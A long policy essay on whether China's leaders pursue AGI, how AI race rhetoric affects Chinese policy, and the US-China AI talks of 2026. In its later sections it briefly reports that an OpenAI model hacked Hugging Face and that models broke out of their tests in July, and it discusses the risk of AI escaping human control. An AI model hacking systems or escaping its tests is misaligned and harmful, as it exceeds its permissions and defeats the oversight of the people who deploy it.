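The fullest case that China's leaders are pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. Johnson argues that the Communist Party sees frontier research and widespread use of AI as two parts of one strategy. Widespread use brings growth and public support, while research could eventually give the state an AGI it controls.

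Johnson's best evidence is what state institutions have done. Two national ministries backed the Beijing institute. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures to pool computing power, build training datasets, create platforms for evaluating AGI, and explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up an AGI software center in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a program that divided AGI into several subfields, the same month Xi told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI.

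The Five-Year Plan, which came out five months after Johnson's article, gives some support to its account of local experiments feeding into national strategy. The plan's phrase about exploring paths is very close to the wording of the city of Beijing's 2023 measures. An idea that began in one city's policy had reached the country's most important planning document.

Other parts of Johnson's argument are weaker. He treats the industry ministry's support for "general large models" as support for AGI, but the same meeting also promoted models built for particular industries, and its purpose was to upgrade manufacturing. He describes AI Plus as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although its numerical targets measure how widely people and companies use AI, not how capable the AI is. He also cites Alibaba's chief executive as evidence of what the party-state believes.

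### The case that everyday use comes first

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story of a US-China race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading" and says China's strategy favors long-term development. Concordia AI reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the 15th Five-Year Plan. It reads the plan's word "exploring" as deliberately cautious, because the word doesn't imply that AGI is near or that anyone knows how to build it. The plan also supports industry-specific models, robots and several competing technical approaches, so the government is not relying solely on ever larger language models.

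Costigan notes that AGI is in the plan for the next five years but not in the work report for the next twelve months, which suggests that the leaders consider it worthwhile but not urgent. State funding seems to reflect the same priority. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for the Chinese business magazine Caixin, Chen (2026) describes the plan's tone on AI as subdued and says that state funding favors industrial automation over cutting-edge research.

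This reading has a weakness too, because it relies on what the government chooses to publish. A government racing for AGI might well keep quiet about it to avoid provoking tighter export controls. A term's absence from a speech to foreign delegates is particularly weak evidence of what the speaker wants.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their articles suggest. Johnson accepts that China wants to spread AI through its economy, and few on the other side think China's leaders oppose AGI. In 2025 Costigan described the leaders as tacitly supportive, provided that whatever ends up being called AGI is useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The two sides mostly disagree about how much AGI matters to the leaders compared with factory productivity, chips and jobs. The statements from late 2026 suggest it still matters less than all three.

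### What a state drive for AGI would look like

A government's actions are harder to fake than its words. If it expected AGI soon and wanted to build it first, it would probably do several things that outsiders could at least partly observe.

| What we would expect | What is visible |
|---|---|
| One or two chosen labs get the best chips and most of the money | In 2025 the researcher Kristy Loke saw no sign of "handpicked AGI champions"; many companies compete |
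| Computing power goes to a few enormous training sites | Mixed: the plan would explore very large clusters, but also wants to pool capacity for many users |
| Labs may use whichever chips are fastest | The government pushes data centers toward Chinese chips, and allows some use of foreign ones |
| The best models stay secret | Leaders praise open models that anyone can download |
| Officials have yearly goals for AGI | The annual work report does not mention it |

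Computing power is the most informative item because a frontier model needs so much of it. The smuggling estimates that Feith cites imply that China has computing power equal to about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the state gave one lab a tenth of that, equivalent to 200,000 H100s, other companies would notice the loss.

So far, the government has mainly tried to use scattered chips more efficiently. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the 2026 forum that the National Unified Computing Power Network is meant to send work to data centers with spare capacity. The plan also encourages organizations to rent computing from large cloud companies instead of running their own small data centers. About 28 percent of Chinese computing is in the cloud by one measure, compared with about 60 percent in the United States. Triolo notes that the plan aims to make computing cheaper for small and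 medium-sized companies, which would be an odd use of scarce chips in a crash program to build AGI.

The very large clusters are harder to interpret because a site built to serve AI tools to millions of factories could later train a frontier model. A country can therefore prepare for AGI without having decided to pursue it, and Chinese leaders may prefer to keep that choice open. A secret military program could also exist, though a large one would be hard to hide from the companies that supply its chips and electricity.

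### Companies with larger ambitions

The heads of some Chinese AI companies talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said he wants to create it. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Such statements can attract investors and researchers whether or not the government shares the ambition, so they are poor evidence of state policy.

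The state steers companies mostly through money. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, writes in the 2026 forum that the government does not order them to build specific models or use particular chips, but makes it cheaper to do what it wants. The finance ministry has proposed that government agencies treat Chinese products as 20 percent cheaper when comparing bids. A Chinese server priced at 100,000 yuan would count as 80,000 and beat a foreign one priced at 90,000. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, adapted its models to domestic chips before the plan was final because it needed to do so to win large public contracts. Subsidies have reportedly also cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips.

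These incentives reward companies for selling useful AI on Chinese hardware, not for reaching AGI. But the plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. A company that believes in AGI could therefore pursue it partly with public money, even if no senior official had decided that China should pursue it.

Once a company succeeds, the state tends to claim its work as a national achievement. Moonshot AI, a private company, developed Kimi K3, a very large open model. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the party newspaper *Global Times*, presents the model as a member of the "China team" in AI. American readers could easily mistake this for evidence that the government planned the model.

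### Jobs and stability

The party's claim to rule depends heavily on rising living standards, so its leaders have reason to fear mass layoffs and the protests that could follow. Chen connects the plan's subdued tone to this fear. He writes that 42 percent of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and that the entry-level jobs they hope for are among the most exposed to AI.

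The government paid more attention to AI's effect on work over the course of 2026. The Five-Year Plan includes several instructions for officials to monitor that effect and help people retrain. In July, four central agencies called for a system to assess it and for steering innovation toward uses that create jobs (Jiemian News, 2026). On October 10, the labor ministry announced a program to promote employment as AI develops (Zhongxin Jingwei, 2026).

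The State Council's General Office then issued the most detailed document so far, with 18 tasks in six areas. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, published its text, which includes these instructions:

- Introduce AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
- Be cautious about how widely and how fast labor-intensive industries adopt AI, and limit the shock to their workers as far as possible.
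- Encourage companies to try a "buffer period", in which they warn workers before a large rollout of AI and help them move to other jobs.
- Assess the risk to employment when reviewing certain AI projects that could eliminate many jobs.

Most of the document's instructions are mildly worded. Companies are only "encouraged" to warn their workers, and the document does not say how many job losses would be too many. It also repeats the instruction to carry out AI Plus in depth. Provincial officials must therefore spread AI quickly while protecting jobs from it, and will probably favor whichever goal their superiors measure more closely.

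China's government has told its officials that some industries should adopt AI more slowly for the sake of workers, which Trump's June order did not do. But the Chinese document does not cover how companies train frontier models. Its assessments of employment risk apply to projects that put AI to use, so a lab could build a system capable of doing most office work without carrying one out. In both countries, then, concern about jobs has so far had little effect on the development of AGI.

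Officials may have been responding to public complaints, unemployment figures or their own forecasts, but no published source shows which mattered most. The government had announced early in the year that it was preparing a document on AI and jobs, so the October text was not a sudden reaction to an event.

### Online opinion and censorship

Chinese internet users constantly complain about companies and local officials, and the authorities watch what they write, so a local grievance can become a national problem within days. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes how officials let a new technology spread and step in quickly once concrete harm appears, an approach the Five-Year Plan calls "trigger-based regulation". They often delay sweeping action until a problem is widespread and politically salient. A scandal over an AI product could therefore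 lead to new rules faster in China than in the United States, where Congress would have to agree on a bill.

Censors can keep individual complaints from becoming a shared demand. Since 2016 the government has run regular campaigns against online rumors, abuse and other content it disapproves of, and in November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the online environment. If censors remove posts about layoffs caused by AI, people who have lost their jobs may not discover how many others are in the same position. Officials may still know about the posts, because censors have to find them to delete them.

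The government tries to shape opinion as well as respond to it. Xinhua's summary (2026) of the October jobs document ends with an instruction to strengthen "publicity and guidance" and create a favorable social atmosphere. This makes online discussion a poor measure of what Chinese people think about AI. If few people express worry online, it could mean that few are worried, that worried people have learned to keep quiet, or that censors have removed their posts. There is very little evidence that online opinion changed a particular Chinese AI policy in 2026.

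### Delegates and their proposals

Each March, delegates to the national legislature and its advisory body can submit proposals to the government. In 2026, many proposals were about AI, and a few dealt with severe risks. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of another security company, 360, warned about AI agents that hack. Both recommended using AI for cyber defense, which their companies sell.

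Miao Wei, a former industry minister, wanted several government departments to prepare for AI emergencies together and hold regular drills. He had no obvious product to sell, and his proposal resembles the emergency response systems Xi had asked for in 2025.

Proposals like these let well-connected people put ideas before ministries, but they are weak evidence of public pressure, because delegates do not win their seats in competitive elections and have good reason to propose what leaders already favor. Delegates are closer to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs than to representatives under pressure from voters.

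### Local governments chasing central targets

Some of the strongest pressure in the Chinese system comes from above. Local officials hope for promotion and central funding, so many respond to a new national slogan by drawing up local plans. By December 2026, China had more than 30 national pilot bases for AI applications, and the city of Chongqing had its own five-year AI plan. Arcesati notes that even local governments short of money have joined in.

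Data centers are the clearest example of how this can go wrong. American towns have banned them, but Chinese local governments raced to build them to meet digitalization targets, often without checking whether the area had enough electricity or customers. The Five-Year Plan now calls for "orderly construction", which Schaefer interprets as the central government taking back control over where data centers go. Chinese residents may also object to a data center, but they can't vote on it, and the officials who approve it may gain more from building it than from listening to them.

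The same incentives affect the evidence on AGI. City officials may announce a program for 通用人工智能 because they believe human-level AI is coming, or because the term attracts funding. Anhui offered large subsidies to competition winners who set up their projects in the province, which looks more like ordinary economic development than preparation for AGI. Johnson's list of local programs shows that the term had become respectable, but it is weaker evidence of what the Politburo believes.

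Local reporting can also make national progress look greater than it is. In December the state planning agency said that AI had reached more than 80 percent penetration in key industries. That is above China's 2027 target of 70 percent, but the target is for devices, agents and applications, and the announcement did not define penetration, so the two numbers may measure different things. If 80 factories out of 100 each used AI only to spot scratches on finished parts, penetration could be 80 percent while almost all the work stayed the same.

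### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey of seven countries, which included 2,036 people in China, gives some idea of Chinese opinion. China's support for regulating AI was among the highest, alongside that of the United Kingdom and the United States. Chinese respondents preferred rules made by the government to those made by companies, and national rules to international ones. The preference for national rules is awkward for Xi, who tells foreign audiences that AI needs global governance.

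China was also the only country of the seven without a clear preference for safety over innovation. Chinese respondents leaned toward safety, but the result narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.072). If Chinese people had no preference, a difference at least this large would still turn up about 7 percent of the time. The survey is therefore compatible with a modest preference for safety and does not show that Chinese people are indifferent to it.

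The other survey, conducted for *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), was about military AI. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, to rate six uses of AI that differed in whether the system was involved in killing and how much a human controlled it. Weapons that kill without human control were the least popular use in every country.

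Chinese answers need particular care because people who live under censorship may avoid saying anything that sounds critical of the government, even in an anonymous survey. Agreeing that the government should regulate AI is a safe answer, so the high support for regulation may partly reflect caution. Chinese respondents have also heard less open debate about the alternatives than people in the other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg matched their sample to the population by age, gender and education, but people who join survey panels may still differ from those who don't. Older villagers who rarely go online are probably underrepresented.

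Comparisons between answers are more reliable than overall levels of support. If respondents rate every military use of AI two points higher out of caution, their ranking of the six uses stays the same. Lundgren and Tallberg's paired proposals have a similar advantage, because the two proposals could differ in several ways at once and the politically correct choice was seldom obvious.

Neither survey shows how important AI is to Chinese people compared with wages, housing or health care. A good measure would help explain the October jobs document, because leaders have more reason to act on a worry people think about every day than on one they mention only when a pollster asks.

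## Does American talk of a race change Chinese policy or the chance of agreement?

American talk of a race could push China's leaders to speed up, but there is little direct evidence that it has changed Chinese policy. The two governments still started talks on AI in 2026 and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. But no known agreement between them limits how fast either country develops AI, and President Trump has cited American leadership as a reason to avoid new limits.

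### How talk could start a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early to warn that describing AI as a race is risky in itself, apart from the risks of an actual race. They granted that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead the world in AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, returned to the subject in a 2026 book chapter called *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fear is that people who expect a race will create one, in roughly these steps:

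1. American leaders describe AI as a contest that one country will win, and take steps they consider defensive, such as restricting chip sales.
2. Chinese leaders cannot be sure that the steps are defensive. In case the United States is seeking permanent dominance, they put more money into chips and frontier models.
3. American leaders see the spending and take it as proof that China was racing all along.
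4. Both governments speed up, and both leave less time for safety.

Even if neither state is lying or hostile, the things one does to feel safer can make the other feel less safe. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, and AI may be especially prone to it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a data center looks much the same from above whether it runs chatbots or trains a system for cyberattacks.

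Talk of winning can also narrow the political choices of the people who use it, a point made in a set of Cambridge essays described in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. A president who has promised victory will find it hard to win support for an agreement that gives neither country the lead.

### A two-country example

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives invented scores for each outcome, with the American score first.

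| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| United States races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. But a country that holds back alone gets nothing, so each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

If each government thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other will hold back, holding back is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). Racing is worth 4.8 (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 3), so both hold back. Now suppose that a few speeches about global dominance lower that confidence to 40 percent without changing either country's goals. Holding back is then worth 4 and racing 4.2, so both race and end up with 3 points each instead of 10. Racing becomes the better choice once confidence falls below about 43 percent.

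The example depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. Someone who believes that the first country to build AGI will gain a permanent advantage would dispute that. If racing alone is worth 12 instead of 6, a government does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back, so reassurance doesn't help. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore damages cooperation more than ordinary mistrust does.

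The danger of losing control of AI, however, makes racing less attractive. If a country that races alone has a one in four chance of losing control of what it builds and getting nothing, its average payoff falls from 12 points to 9. Holding back is then the better choice again, provided each government is at least 75 percent confident that the other will hold back too.

Much of the disagreement over racing is about whether American choices affect China's. The forum post *counter considerations on ai arms races* notes that supporters of racing usually claim China would race whatever the United States did. If they are right, American restraint would gain nothing, and American talk of a race would not change what China does.

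### The "dangerous fiction" and the triple risk

Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it a fiction that the United States and China are both racing for lasting global dominance through AI, though he does not deny that they compete. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he says that people in the West increasingly use this story to justify "progress at all costs". He considers the story dangerous because it could lead governments into the race it describes.

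Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of such a race. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war, because a government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively could strike before the balance of power shifted for good. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a likely place for a conflict. The third is that people lose control of AI much more intelligent than they are. A race makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy.

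They quote a 2025 warning that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. Two of the three people who wrote the warning, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, had also promoted the race. Schmidt chaired the national commission on AI, and Wang had told Trump that America must win the AI war.

The paper makes a much stronger case that a race would be dangerous than that talk of a race would cause one. It says China "may feel compelled" to race if the race narrative takes hold, but gives no example of this happening. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also said that the two countries were not yet racing, although the rhetoric had moved in that direction.

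This creates a problem for the self-fulfilling argument. Americans have warned of an AI race with China since 2017. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In his farewell address, which Abiri quotes, President Biden insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" on AI. If China's leaders are still not racing for AGI after all this, the talk can't have much effect on them. Ó hÉigeartaigh could reply that the danger is still to come, since the US government made dominance its official aim only in 2025 and a state may take years to change direction. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument a forecast, which past evidence can only partly support.

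### What moves Chinese policy?

The Trump administration published its plan for "Winning the Race" three days before the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai in July 2025. According to some accounts from the conference, the plan weakened Chinese advocates of safety rules, presumably because their opponents could now say that China would be slowing down alone.

Remarks at a conference are weak evidence about policy, and China's leaders kept talking about safety afterward. Xi had warned about AI's risks before the American plan and was still calling for human control of AI a year after it. Safety advocates may have lost private arguments inside ministries, but there is no sign that the leadership stopped supporting them.

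The best-documented case of one country's words changing the other's policy is of China influencing the United States. After China's 2017 AI plan, an American national commission cited China's ambitions when it recommended more military spending and tighter export controls. If the two countries are in a spiral of reacting to each other, there is more evidence of American reactions to China than of Chinese reactions to the United States.

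The main rival explanation for Chinese policy is that China is responding to limits on its access to foreign chips and pursuing an older ambition to make its own. In 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's chip export controls, the government set up a national fund to invest in the chip industry. The current Five-Year Plan puts domestic chips and computing power first and says little about AGI. Those priorities fit this explanation, whereas a plan written mainly in response to American talk of AGI would probably discuss it more.

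However, the effects of American rhetoric are hard to separate from those of chip limits, because Chinese officials interpret the limits partly by what American officials say about them. A ban meant to keep chips from China's military looks different if American officials also promise global dominance.

In July 2025 American language hardened while export rules loosened, as the administration published its plan and allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China again. China's push for self-reliance apparently didn't ease in response, as it should have if the limits alone were driving it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" from China for the more powerful H200 because the Chinese were trying to build their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

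That result best fits China's older ambitions, but it doesn't rule out some influence from American talk of a race. It also fits caution about a supplier whose government had changed its rules several times in a year.

November 2026 was closer to the reverse case, in which American rhetoric softens while chip limits tighten. If China's leaders respond mainly to rhetoric, they should become somewhat more relaxed in 2027. If they respond mainly to chip limits, they should spend even more on domestic chips. If older ambitions drive them, neither change should have much effect.

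Researchers could also use the methods that Barberá and colleagues applied to Congress to check, day by day, whether Chinese policy journals publish more about AGI after American speeches or after new chip rules. An internal document that cited an American statement to justify a budget would be even stronger evidence. Public complaints by Chinese officials are weaker evidence, because they lose nothing by blaming the United States.

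### Who can afford to propose cooperation?

In the United States, describing AI as a race makes cooperation with China easy to attack. Senator Bernie Sanders drew criticism in 2026 for holding a panel on AI with Chinese scientists. Anyone who sees AI as a contest that one side must win can describe a Chinese scientist as an opponent, and a discussion of shared dangers as a trick to slow America down.

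It is hard to say how much the race frame contributed to the criticism, because Sanders already had many opponents for wanting to stop data center construction and pause advanced AI. We also can't tell from one episode how many other politicians kept quiet because they expected the same treatment.

The Trump administration discussed AI with Chinese officials in the same year and presented the results as an achievement. Bessent combined the talks with a promise that American labs would keep their lead. A politician known for being tough on China can probably negotiate with less political risk than one who is not.

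Other supporters of talks have made arguments that fit the idea of a race with China. In July, former US officials argued that dialogue would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument is a sensible way to win over skeptics in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials who read it a reason to reveal less.

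Some company leaders now argue for cooperation more openly. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international rules. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to check each other's compliance. Sam Altman, who in 2017 had warned American officials that China was already racing for AGI, said OpenAI had slowed development before and would do so again.

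### China's plan for global governance

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the Shanghai conference on July 26, 2025. Its 13 points call for countries to share infrastructure, data and open models, help poorer countries use AI, and work together on safety and technical standards, with a central role for the United Nations. The plan is not binding and sets no limits on frontier models. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the international AI organization that 29 countries signed up to a year later.

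There are good reasons for skepticism. The plan appeared three days after an American document about dominance, and the contrast made China look good. Roytburg notes that Xi's remarks about human control during his 2026 White House visit similarly let Beijing present itself as the responsible party. No major Western democracy has joined the new organization.

China would also gain from the openness it recommends. Pakistan, a founding member of the organization, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, which Xi was pressing Trump to loosen the same week.

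A self-interested proposal can still be good. Clement Delangue runs Hugging Face, which an OpenAI model hacked in July. He told the Security Council that his staff used an open Chinese model to defend their systems because the safeguards on closed American models blocked their requests. A harder test of China's intentions would be whether it accepts terms that go against its interests, such as letting foreigners test its most capable models.

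### The talks of 2026

The two governments discussed AI at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The table shows what followed in 2026.

| Date | Who met | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 13–15 | Trump and Xi, Beijing | Agreement to hold talks between the governments |
| Week of September 21 | Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, New York | First AI dialogue; the US proposes a system for reporting incidents |
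| September 23–25 | Trump and Xi, Washington | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents |
| November 19 | Trump and Xi, Shenzhen | A pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions |

CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither government's summary of the May meeting between Trump and Xi explicitly mentioned the rivalry over technology. China's foreign ministry announced planned talks between the two governments on AI four days after Trump left, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

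The first dialogue on AI took place within the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). One advantage is that these officials already meet often. But covering AI and tariffs in the same talks means a trade dispute could interrupt discussions of safety, and either side could ask for a trade concession in return for progress on AI.

On the morning of September 24, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The next day, the White House announced the new dialogue and incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the working groups it created.

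The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls it the "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two sides are negotiating about AI far more capable than people. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

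Bessent explained the purpose of the talks in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, as the two-country example suggests talks should. A working channel could keep each government's confidence in the other from falling below the tipping point.

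Sharing testing methods may be the easiest kind of cooperation, because it doesn't depend on trust. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. They compare safety research to the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, which the United States told the Soviet Union about during the Cold War. The comparison is imperfect because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army.

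The Shenzhen pledge is harder to assess. On television the next day, Bessent first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first version of the pledge but perhaps not the second. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

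Trump and Xi reached an agreement even though the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on renting chips abroad three days before they met in Shenzhen, so rivalry over chips evidently does not rule out narrow deals. Talk of a race may still make a larger agreement to limit AI development less likely. The most direct evidence is Trump's statement in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI that week, so he might have opposed such limits even without a Chinese rival.

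In early December the incident channel was still mainly a promise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear whether incidents like those in July, when models broke out of their tests, would be serious enough to report. The governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November, but no public account of a working session separate from the leaders' meeting had appeared. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
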